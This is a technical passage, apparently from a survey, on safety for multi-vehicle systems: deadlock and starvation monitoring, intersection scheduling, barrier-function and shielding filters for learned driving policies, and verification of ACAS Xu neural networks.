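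In an ordered method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, each vehicle can rely only on promises from vehicles earlier in a fixed order. This works at the junction if the second train makes its promise first. It does not work for a full loop of robots, where each can promise to leave its cell only if the next robot also leaves. Joint certification can handle such a loop because it checks all the promises at once. The ordered method also requires engineers to find suitable promises themselves, whereas the method by Adalat and colleagues searches for them automatically.

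### Detecting deadlock and starvation in operation

Without a guarantee of arrival, operators have to watch for vehicles that have stopped making progress. They can look for deadlocks with a program that records which vehicle each one is waiting for. If A waits for B, B waits for C and C waits for A, they may be deadlocked. The program must then check whether any of them has another route and whether all three could move at once, as PIBT allows on a loop.

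Livelock is harder to spot because the vehicles are still moving. A program can look for it by storing every combination of positions and checking for repeats. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev et al.) uses this check in a method called Repeat-State Escape. If the moves chosen by CS-PIBT would lead to a combination that has already occurred, the program forbids one of the moves responsible and runs CS-PIBT again before any vehicle moves. With this method, HMAGAT solved 1,576 of 1,600 tasks instead of 1,556, but DMM, which already solved nearly all of them, did not improve. In a warehouse where new tasks keep arriving, the record would also need to include destinations, since vehicles often have good reason to return to the same positions.

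Starvation occurs when traffic keeps moving but one vehicle never reaches its destination. A fleet average can hide this, so operators should track how long each vehicle has gone without getting closer to its destination. PIBT's priorities already count the steps since a robot last reached a destination, so a very high priority can trigger an alarm. On a map that meets the loop condition, a wait longer than diam(G) × n steps means that one of the theorem's assumptions has failed. That limit is usually too long for a practical alarm. For 100 robots on an open 20-by-20 grid, it is 3,800 steps. Operators can set a lower threshold based on normal journey times.

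Preventing starvation usually reduces throughput. Suppose robots use a narrow aisle in both directions. One robot can enter per step, but each change of direction takes four steps while the aisle clears. If k robots pass before each change, the aisle carries k/(k + 4) robots per step. A robot that reaches the front of its queue just as its side's turn ends waits k + 8 steps while the other group passes and the aisle changes direction twice. Increasing k from 4 to 16 raises throughput from 0.5 to 0.8 robots per step but lengthens this wait from 12 to 24 steps. If the scheduler always favours the longer queue and has no limit on k, a robot on the quieter side may never get through.

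Operators can therefore set the longest acceptable wait, then choose the largest group size that meets it. They can also limit how many vehicles enter a busy area. In the tests of CS-PIBT with MAGAT, doubling the number of robots from 100 to 200 on the same map cut the success rate from 97% to 59%, so admitting fewer robots at a time may get more work done. Replacing two-way dead-end aisles with one-way loops can also help, because the loops meet PIBT's condition for guaranteed arrival and the aisles don't, though some journeys will be longer.

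## Filtering commands when vehicles need distance to brake

On a warehouse grid, a shield can list and reserve the cells that a braking robot will cross. Cars at an intersection have continuous positions and speeds, and each command is an acceleration rather than a move to the next cell. The safety check must therefore determine whether, given the vehicles' current positions, speeds and limits, any set of future commands would take all of them across without a conflict. If there is none, a conflict is unavoidable, even if the cars are still some way apart.

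### An intersection as a job shop

A direct search would have to try infinitely many acceleration patterns for every car. For an intersection with a single shared area, Colombo and Del Vecchio (2012), in *Efficient algorithms for collision avoidance at intersections*, turned the question into one about times. Ahn and Del Vecchio (2015), in *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling*, extended the result to intersections where paths cross in several places.

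Job-shop scheduling comes from factory planning. Each job visits certain machines in a fixed order, and each machine handles one job at a time. At an intersection, each vehicle is a job, and each conflict area (the patch of road around a point where two paths cross) is a machine.

A car enters a conflict area earliest by accelerating as hard as it can and latest by braking as hard as it can. It can also enter at any time in between, because more throttle never makes it cover less distance and a small change in throttle changes its position only slightly. A program can therefore search for entry times first and compute the accelerations afterward.

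Suppose the paths of two cars cross at a conflict area 5 m long. Each car can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² and must keep its speed between 2 and 10 m/s. Car A travels at 10 m/s and car B at 8 m/s, and both are 21 m from the area.

- **Car A** is already at top speed, so it enters after 21 ÷ 10 = 2.1 seconds at the earliest. If it brakes, it covers 10t − t² metres in t seconds, which reaches 21 m at 3.0 seconds.
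- **Car B** can reach 10 m/s in 1 second, covering 9 m, and needs another 1.2 seconds for the remaining 12 m. Its earliest entry is at 2.2 seconds. If it brakes, it slows to 2 m/s over 3 seconds and 15 m, then takes another 3 seconds for the last 6 m. Its latest entry is at 6.0 seconds.

The table compares this with the same two speeds at a distance of 9 m.

| Distance to the area | Window for A | Window for B | If A goes first | If B goes first |
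|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 2.1–3.0 s | 2.2–6.0 s | A leaves at 2.6 s, so B can follow | B leaves at 2.7 s, so A can follow |
| 9 m | 0.9–1.0 s | 1.0–1.35 s | A leaves at 1.4 s, too late for B | B leaves at 1.5 s, too late for A |

At 21 m both orders work. At 9 m neither does, so no command to either car can prevent a conflict.

For a larger intersection, let Tᵢⱼ be the time at which vehicle j enters area i, and Pᵢⱼ the earliest time at which it can then leave. A schedule is safe if it meets two conditions:

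- Every Tᵢⱼ lies between the earliest and latest times at which vehicle j can enter area i.
- For any two vehicles j and k that share area i, either Pᵢⱼ ≤ Tᵢₖ or Pᵢₖ ≤ Tᵢⱼ, so one leaves before the other enters.

Ahn and Del Vecchio prove that a safe schedule exists exactly when a safe set of commands exists.

### Why the problem is hard, and how bounds help

Job-shop scheduling is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the "or" in the second condition, because each pair of vehicles that shares an area adds a choice of which goes first. These choices affect one another, since a vehicle that waits at one area reaches the next one later.

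The 2015 paper gives an example with three cars and three areas. Car 1 crosses area 1 and then area 3, car 2 crosses area 2 and then area 1, and car 3 crosses area 3 and then area 2. Two cars share each area and can cross it in either order, which makes eight combinations. One combination can never work because every car has to wait for another: car 2 goes first in area 1, car 3 in area 2, and car 1 in area 3. Whether the other seven work depends on the timing. With 30 pairs of cars that each share an area, there would be more than a billion combinations.

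Realistic acceleration also makes the problem harder because a car's window for its second area depends nonlinearly on how fast it was going at the first. In *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, Ahn and Del Vecchio (2016) therefore replace the exact problem with two simpler ones. Both are mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear conditions with yes-or-no choices. Commercial software often solves them quickly.

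Each program minimises the maximum lateness, the longest time by which any car misses its latest possible entry time. A maximum lateness of zero means the program has found a valid schedule.

The lower-bound problem gives cars more freedom than real cars have. It uses realistic motion up to the first conflict area but lets cars change speed instantly after that. If this problem has no valid schedule, then real cars have no valid schedule either.

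The upper-bound problem gives the cars less freedom than they really have. Each car can choose only when it enters its first conflict area, and from then on it must accelerate as hard as possible. To be safe, the program also calculates the clearing time as if the car had entered at its minimum speed, regardless of its actual speed. If this problem has a valid schedule, so do the real cars.

The program can reject an order that real cars could manage, as the two cars at 21 m show. A car that enters at 2 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 1.45 seconds to cross the 5 m area. If A enters first, at 2.1 seconds, the upper-bound problem keeps the area closed until 3.55 seconds. B can wait that long, so the program accepts this order. If B enters first, at 2.2 seconds, the area stays closed until 3.65 seconds. A cannot wait beyond 3.0 seconds, so the program rejects this order. The error shrinks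 when cars have a narrower range of speeds. With a minimum of 8 m/s, the assumed crossing time falls to 0.58 seconds, close to the 0.5 seconds that a car needs at full speed.

When the lower-bound problem has a valid schedule but the upper-bound problem has none, the true answer is unknown, and the system has to intervene in case the cars are in danger. The intervention may be unnecessary, but Ahn and Del Vecchio limit this error by proving that whenever the upper-bound problem has no valid schedule, no commands could have kept the cars apart in somewhat enlarged conflict areas.

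### A supervisor that never blocks itself

Ahn and Del Vecchio build a supervisor on the upper-bound problem. They designed it for human drivers, but it can check a learned policy's commands in the same way. Every 0.1 seconds it does the following:

1. It predicts where the vehicles will be after 0.1 seconds if they follow the proposed commands.
2. It solves the upper-bound problem from that predicted state.
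3. If there is a valid schedule, it allows the commands and stores a plan that follows the schedule.
4. If there is none, it applies the next 0.1 seconds of the plan it stored earlier, then computes a new plan from the state that follows.

The supervisor works only if it has a safe plan whenever it reaches step 4. Ahn and Del Vecchio prove by induction that it always does, provided that one existed at the start. They call this property non-blocking. If a valid schedule exists now and the cars follow it for 0.1 seconds, the same schedule with 0.1 seconds subtracted from each of its times is still valid.

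In a simulation with 20 vehicles and 48 conflict areas, the supervisor never needed more than 0.05 seconds per step. It saved time by accepting the first valid schedule it found instead of searching for the best one. The 0.05 seconds is a measurement rather than a proven limit, and because the problem is NP-hard, some cases may take much longer. A designer could handle these by treating a late answer as a "no" and following the stored plan, which is still safe.

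For an intersection with a single conflict area, Colombo and Del Vecchio's approximate method runs in time polynomial in the number of vehicles. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (Ahn, Rizzi and colleagues, 2016) extends the problem to include measurement errors and vehicles that the supervisor cannot control. Its method calculates when each uncontrolled vehicle might be in the intersection and schedules the controlled vehicles around those times. The exact version becomes impractical with many controlled vehicles, but there is a faster version with a known limit on its error.

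The 2016 supervisor for several conflict areas has no such allowance for uncertainty. It also assumes that each car follows a known path and that each lane has only one car, so it doesn't cover rear-end collisions. Ahn and Del Vecchio set the minimum speed above zero, so the cars must always keep moving. A safe schedule therefore takes every car through the intersection without deadlock.

### Control barrier functions

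When the supervisor intervenes, it replaces the commands for all the vehicles. A safety filter can make smaller corrections. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, which measures how much safety margin is left.

Let h(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance between two cars minus the clearance they must keep. The state is safe if h(x) is at least zero. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

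h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(current state),

where λ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With λ = 0.2, the margin can lose at most a fifth of its value in one step. A margin that starts positive then never becomes negative, as long as every step meets the condition.

At each step, the filter looks for the command u that is closest to the policy's command u₀:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to the condition on every margin and the limits on braking, acceleration and steering.

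If u₀ already meets all the conditions, the filter leaves it unchanged. Filters usually use linear versions of the conditions, which makes choosing the command a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

### When no command is good enough

The condition covers only the next step or so and doesn't account for a car's stopping distance. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 12 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12 m to stop. The filter runs every 0.1 seconds with λ = 0.2.

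The car covers 1.2 m per step, which is within the permitted fifth of the margin until the margin falls to 6 m, so the filter lets the car continue at full speed until then. To keep meeting the condition, the car would then have to lose a fifth of its speed in each step, which is a deceleration of 24 m/s². Its brakes provide only a quarter of that, so the optimisation has no solution. The car needs 12 m to stop and has only 6 m left, so it hits the obstacle.

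A smaller λ makes the filter act earlier. With λ = 0.05, the required deceleration is exactly 6 m/s², but the car has to start slowing down 24 m from the obstacle, twice its stopping distance. The same setting fails again at 50 km/h, where it would require almost 7 m/s².

When the optimisation has no solution, a filter can relax the condition slightly or order an emergency stop, but neither is then guaranteed to prevent a collision. The filter therefore needs recursive feasibility, which means that if an acceptable command exists now, one will also exist at every later step.

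### Checking the whole braking plan

A filter can account for braking distance by checking a complete backup plan before it accepts a command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a simple version. At each step, the shield simulates the policy's proposed command followed by the backup plan. If the plan safely reaches a state that is certain to stay safe, such as a standstill, the vehicle carries out the command. Otherwise it follows the backup plan.

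The proof shows in two cases that the vehicle always has a safe way to stop. If the shield accepts the command, it has just checked that the next state has a working backup plan. If the shield rejects the command, the vehicle takes the next step of its previous backup plan, and the rest of that plan still works. In the example, the shield would let the car keep its speed until it was about 12 m from the obstacle.

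The computing time grows in proportion to the length of the path the shield simulates. If the check runs out of time, the shield can safely reject the command.

Bastani tested the method on a standard control problem, a moving cart that has to keep a pole upright. The policy had trained on runs of 200 steps. When he extended the runs to 1,000 steps, nearly all the states the unshielded policy visited were unsafe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. The proof assumes the vehicle's motion is known exactly and involves no randomness.

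Like the simple shield in Jin and colleagues' grid tests, this one can leave a robot stopped in front of an obstacle it could steer around. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a planner that searches a few steps ahead for a more useful response. The planner may use only states from which the backup plan still works, so the guarantee still holds. Across 13 tasks, the resulting shield intervened 76% less often than Bastani's method once training had converged, and the policies earned 29% more reward. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

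### Combining a braking plan with a barrier function

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, combine the two ideas in a filter called BH-CBF, short for backup-horizon control barrier function. Instead of the current margin, it uses the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route:

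B(x) = the minimum of h over all the steps of the braking plan that starts from x.

The filter then requires B(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(current state). Full braking always satisfies this condition, because once the vehicles have followed the plan for one step, the filter has already counted all the remaining steps, and their smallest margin cannot be lower than before. The optimisation therefore always has a solution, even when braking is limited.

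Suppose the car travelling at 12 m/s is 13.5 m from the stationary one and its policy proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². It needs 12 m to stop, so B is 1.5 m. After one step at the proposed acceleration, it would have 12.3 m left and need 12.6 m. Each method responds differently:

- Model predictive shielding rejects the command and brakes at the full 6 m/s².
- BH-CBF with λ = 1 reduces the acceleration to about 1.5 m/s², the highest value that still leaves room to stop.
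- BH-CBF with λ = 0.5 also preserves half of the spare 1.5 m, so it brakes gently, at about 2.3 m/s².

With many vehicles, the condition for each pair depends on both vehicles' commands. Xu and colleagues split this condition so that each vehicle can compute its own command. Every vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step, and its neighbours use these to predict its braking path. Each pair divides the spare distance between their braking paths, and each vehicle may use only its share. The vehicle that is approaching the other gets the larger share. The guarantee holds for any shares that add up to the whole spare distance.

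The exact conditions are too complicated for a quadratic program, so the filter solves an approximate version and then checks the answer against the exact conditions. If the answer fails, the filter corrects it up to three times. If it still fails, the vehicle follows its braking plan, which Xu and colleagues call a fallback. An inaccurate solver can therefore cause unnecessary braking but cannot break the guarantee.

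### How the filters compared

Xu and colleagues tested the filters in simulation, with 16 vehicles on a map of a real roundabout and 12 on a map of a real intersection. To make the test difficult, they used ten policies from early in training, which drove fast and collided often. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on the map it had trained on and three on the other, for a total of 60 runs per filter.

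They also recorded whether the vehicles left the certified set, which contains the states that are safe now and would stay safe if every vehicle started braking.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | – |
| Five one-step barrier filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 for each | – | 5 to 16 ms |
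| Backup barrier filter with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 15.5 ms |
| BH-CBF with a simpler half-and-half split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 14.2 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
| BH-CBF solved centrally for all vehicles | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |
| BH-CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

Every collision under the one-step filters came after a step in which the optimisation had no solution, as the braking example predicts. Imprecise vehicle shapes were not the cause, since a one-step filter with exact shapes still had 0.61 collisions per km, while a version of BH-CBF with approximate shapes had none.

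The fixed-horizon filter had no collisions, but a collision count alone can mislead. In 14 of its 60 runs, the vehicles reached states where the joint braking plan would have broken a required clearance. The filter's guarantee no longer held in those runs, and the vehicles avoided collisions only because the situation did not get worse. The half-and-half split had the same problem in four runs. It compares each vehicle's new path with the other's original braking path, so it can miss a conflict when both vehicles change course at the same time.

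BH-CBF and model predictive shielding differed mainly in how often vehicles braked at full strength. A shielded vehicle fell back to full braking 65.7 times per 1,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, or about once every 1.5 seconds. With BH-CBF, this happened about once every 30 seconds. The difference had little effect on capacity, since 1.18 vehicles per second reached their exits with the shield and 1.20 with BH-CBF. Without any filter, only 0.87 vehicles per second reached their exits, because vehicles that collided had to start again on a new route.

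The simulator matches the model in the proof, as in Pranger and Könighofer's tests, so BH-CBF's zero collisions are mainly a check on the code. The comparison is more informative about the filters without a proof and about each method's drawbacks.

Xu and colleagues also measured computing time as traffic grew. The centralized version of BH-CBF exceeded the 100 ms available per step once there were 20 vehicles. When each vehicle computed its own command, the average time rose only from 3.3 ms with two vehicles to 8.0 ms with 50. Each vehicle only has to consider neighbours it could reach before stopping, and vehicles drive more slowly in dense traffic, so they can reach fewer neighbours.

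### Training with the filter

A barrier condition can also shape the reward during training. *Beyond Safety Filtering* rewards policies for meeting a one-step condition. Xu and colleagues found that this reward helped only slightly. On the training map, without a filter, policies trained with it collided 0.71 times per km, compared with 0.86 for a common reward based on the time to collision. A reward based on the full braking plan reduced the rate to 0.05, but those policies collided 0.59 times per km on the other map, so the reward does not replace the filter.

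Keeping the filter active during further training worked better. Xu and colleagues retrained the ten unsafe policies on both maps with BH-CBF in place, and penalised each policy in proportion to how much the filter changed its commands. No collisions occurred during this training. When they then removed the filter, the policies collided 0.04 times per km, down from 0.89 before retraining. Könighofer and colleagues had seen the opposite in their Snake experiments, where most policies trained with a shield behaved less safely without it. The difference may be because Xu and colleagues' policies had already trained without a filter. The retrained policies still collided occasionally without the filter, so they need it in operation too.

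### The roundabout comparison

Xu and colleagues then compared the retrained policies with human drivers. They used recordings of 1,264 cars and vans driven a total of 115 km through the same roundabout. In the simulation, a controlled vehicle replaced each recorded one, entering at the same time and speed and following the same route.

With BH-CBF active, the vehicles never collided or left the certified set. The median travel time fell 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Only 2.0% of vehicles stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers.

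Entering smaller gaps accounted for most of the time saved. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle that was 3.89 seconds away, while the policies had the same chance at 1.39 seconds. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it allows an entry that forces a circulating vehicle to brake, as long as that vehicle can brake safely. In one case, a circulating vehicle had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s.

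The comparison is uneven because the human drivers were following right-of-way rules and had to guess where other drivers would go, while each simulated vehicle knew every neighbour's route. The simulated vehicles also gave a much rougher ride, with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, about four times as high as for the human drivers. The comparison used only periods without pedestrians or cyclists, who would not cooperate with the filter.

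### What the BH-CBF guarantee assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that BH-CBF prevents collisions under three assumptions:

- **A1: The vehicles move exactly as the model predicts.** The guarantee also applies only at the moments when the filter runs, every 0.1 seconds. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 m between these moments, while the required clearance between cars is only 10 cm, so the proof does not rule out a brief contact in between.
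- **A2: The vehicles start in a safe state from which they can still avoid a collision.** Any vehicle that joins later must preserve this. A car that appears just in front of another at high speed would break the assumption.
- **A3: All the vehicles cooperate.** They share their states, routes and dimensions over a connection with no delays or lost messages. One human driver in an ordinary car is enough to break this assumption.

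The proof does not rule out deadlock, whereas Ahn and Del Vecchio's supervisor does.

### Searching for other ways out

A filter that checks only a braking plan rejects some safe states, as in the example of the train that could escape into a siding. Suppose the two cars from the scheduling example are both travelling at 10 m/s and are 21 m from the conflict area. With brakes of 2 m/s², each needs 25 m to stop, so if both brake, they will stop inside the area. The state is still safe because one car can keep its speed and leave the area after 2.6 seconds, while the other brakes and arrives after 3.0 seconds. A braking-based filter would have intervened earlier to keep the cars out of this state. With stronger brakes, the filter rejects fewer safe states, because cars that can stop in a short distance rarely need another way to avoid a collision.

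*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) uses random search to look for other ways to avoid a collision. Its filter predicts the state that the policy's command would lead to, then simulates hundreds of randomly chosen command sequences from there. If at least one is safe, the filter allows the command and stores the best sequence. If none is, the filter follows the sequence it stored earlier.

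The probability in the title refers to how often the filter intervenes unnecessarily, not to the chance of a collision. The safety proof, like Bastani's, is deterministic and relies on the vehicle always having a stored sequence that the filter has already checked. For this to hold indefinitely, every sampled sequence must end in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain, such as a standstill. The filter must therefore look further ahead than the vehicle's stopping time.

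The probabilistic part answers a different concern, that the random search might miss a safe sequence and cause a needless intervention. The filter draws

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

sequences at each step. If none of them is safe, then with confidence of at least 1 − β, no more than a fraction ε of all the sequences it might have drawn are safe. Park and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 757 sequences. With these values, the filter may still intervene when up to 10% of the possible sequences are safe.

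This limit depends on how the filter chooses its samples. If it rarely draws the one manoeuvre that would work, the fraction of safe sequences is small and the guarantee holds, even though the intervention was unnecessary. Park and colleagues therefore spread the samples over several manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a test with one robot, this filter intervened at 4,672 positions on a map, compared with 5,730 for a filter whose samples clustered around a single manoeuvre, which also left the robot stuck in front of the obstacles. Increasing the number of samples from 379 to 7,569 helped much less, reducing the interventions by only about 4%.

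Park and colleagues also tested the filter with a learned policy at a simulated intersection, using 100 cases for each number of vehicles. Without the filter, the policy caused collisions in 4 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter, there were no collisions. The intervention rate rose from 8% with three vehicles to 38% with five, and some interventions came in cases that would have ended without a collision anyway.

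## Verifying the learned policy itself

Engineers have two reasons to want a proof about the network itself. Some systems have no shield or filter to override the network, perhaps because the vehicle's computer has too little memory or time to run a program that checks each command. Others have a shield, but every intervention causes delay, so engineers want to know where the policy is already safe.

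### How a verifier bounds a network

Most of the networks in this research use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a network with one input x and two ReLUs, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − 2b

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and y must never exceed 1.5. A verifier can't test every value of x, so it works with ranges. Over this range, a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. This bound is too high to prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample, because it combines a = 2, which requires x = 2, with b = 0, which requires x to be 1 or less.

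The verifier can get tighter bounds by splitting the range:

| Range of x | Largest a | Smallest b | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

No bound exceeds 1.5, so the property holds for every x from 0 to 2.

Another method splits the problem into cases where a ReLU is on or off. If b is off, x is at most 1 and y = x. If b is on, x is at least 1 and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. In both cases y is at most 1, which is its exact maximum. The calculation is easy because the network is linear within each case. However, each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on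 every network.

### What an open-loop proof leaves out

The two-ReLU example illustrates open-loop verification, which checks a single output over a range of inputs. Whether vehicles collide depends on a sequence of outputs and on how the vehicles move between them, so proving collision-freedom requires closed-loop verification.

Much of the research on this difference uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tells one aircraft how to turn to avoid another, so it is a separation controller rather than a scheduler, which would decide who may use the airspace and when. Its standard design looks up the advice in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), these tables take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore compressed the tables of an early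 prototype into 45 neural networks that need about 3 MB. The results below concern these experimental networks, not the table-based system.

Once a second, the controller chooses one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. The choice depends on the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There is a separate network of 300 ReLUs for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation.

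In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) prove an open-loop guarantee for one of these networks. They scaled its five inputs, chose a point where the right advice is "clear of conflict", and proved that the network gives this advice for every input within a distance of 0.28 from that point. They verified 177 such regions, though for 52 of them the proof rules out only particular wrong answers.

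Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call properties like these "only sanity checks". A left turn and a right turn may each be a reasonable way to avoid an intruder, but a network that alternates between them can keep the aircraft on a collision course.

### Following every encounter forwards

One way to verify the closed loop is to work out where every possible encounter could lead. Clavière and colleagues assumed that the aircraft detects an intruder 8,000 ft away. They divided the intruder's possible positions and headings at that moment into 198,764 boxes. For each box, their program bounds the network's outputs to find which advice it might give, then calculates everywhere the aircraft could be during the next second. It repeats this for up to 20 seconds. If none of these positions is within 500 ft of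 the other aircraft, every encounter in the box is safe.

Clavière and colleagues proved that 90.3% of the starting states were safe when both aircraft flew at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 ft/s. The computation took 12 days. The other 9.7% may also be safe, because the program overestimates where the aircraft could go and can report collisions that could never happen.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety for unlimited time, but for two simpler systems they built themselves, one advising turns and the other climbs and descents. Their program recalculates the set of reachable states second by second until it stops changing. For the turning system, bounding the networks took 227 CPU-hours, even with speeds fixed at 200 ft/s for the aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder.

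These proofs were sensitive to their assumptions. The method could not prove the turning system safe when the two speeds were equal, or when position measurements could be wrong by 5%. The proof for the climbing system failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. The pilot might still be following old advice when the network reversed it, which could lead to another reversal. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against a second reversal, the proof succeeded again.

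### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a proof for all 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The aircraft using the system also keeps a constant speed, and follows the advice exactly and immediately.
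- The sensors make no errors.

A real system would have to cope with much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

Bak and Tran avoided analysing the networks' layers by rounding the two aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. All states in the same grid cell then get the same advice, so running the network once per cell is enough to find it. The method works with any size or type of network as long as there aren't too many cells. However, any proof applies only to the rounded system, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to install that version.

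The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. **Divide up the unsafe states.** A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. On the first grid, there are four blocks of positions, 11 speed ranges for the aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, five previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion. Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 sets of unsafe states.
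2. **Go back one second.** For each set, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. **Check the advice.** It keeps only the cells in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the unsafe set.
4. **Repeat.** If no earlier states remain, nothing leads to that set. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

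A collision path in the rounded system may not exist in the original, so the program replays each one with the original networks. If the aircraft no longer collide, the program makes the grid finer and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original.

For the full range of speeds, the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft cannot get out of the way in time.

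In another case, the advice itself causes the collision. The intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of the way, but the system turns it back into the intruder's path. Such a controller could still reduce the total number of collisions in simulations, so a good average would not reveal the problem.

A third collision happens 159 seconds into the encounter. A few seconds earlier, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is probably the cause.

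Because many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, they tried again with the aircraft's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. Using a finer grid, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. These speeds are about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, which is faster than an airliner cruises, but the networks are meant to work from 100 ft/s upwards. Just below the tested range, at 964.1 ft/s, the search found another collision under the original networks.

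Even the restricted proof checks for collisions only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 ft/s, two aircraft could pass through the 1,000 ft wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time in between.

### How often random simulation found the failures

Bak and Tran also tested whether random simulations would have found these problems. An earlier evaluation of the networks had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Under the same ideal assumptions as the search, they ran 100 batches of that size with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 with the vertical separation changing.

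| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe runs per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest aircraft speed in an unsafe simulation | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest aircraft speed in a collision found by the search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

With changing altitude, only about seven in 150 million runs were unsafe, so most batches would have had no collisions. Random simulation is less likely to find these cases because a run also has to start with the right amount of time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

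The simulations also missed whole types of failure. In the unsafe level-flight runs, the aircraft averaged only 133 ft/s, against 998 ft/s for the intruder. The search found collisions at much higher speeds, so the minimum speed of 500 ft/s that these runs might suggest would not solve the problem. However, the search cannot estimate how often such encounters would happen in real traffic. Simulations based on recorded flights are used for that.

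### Proving a safe envelope first

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, separate the proof about motion from the proof about the network. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous movement. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers write an envelope, a rule that states which commands are allowed in each state. For a car following another, it might always allow full braking, but allow acceleration only if the car could still stop in time after the next decision.
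2. They prove in the logic that any controller that stays inside the envelope avoids collisions for unlimited time, including between decisions.
3. A program converts the envelope into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.
4. An open-loop verifier checks that the network meets this condition in every state the envelope covers.

If the check succeeds, the guarantee for the envelope also applies to the network. The envelope is much like a shield's list of allowed actions, except that the verifier checks the network against it once, before use, instead of at every step.

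The conditions are often nonlinear, and ordinary verifiers accept only linear ones. Stopping distance, for example, depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues' tool encloses each curve between straight lines and gives the simplified problem to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds an apparent counterexample, the tool checks that region again with the exact condition to remove false alarms.

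One study tested networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend, using an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. Each previous advisory had its own network with 270 ReLUs. The tests covered intruders in level flight and ignored "clear of conflict" advice.

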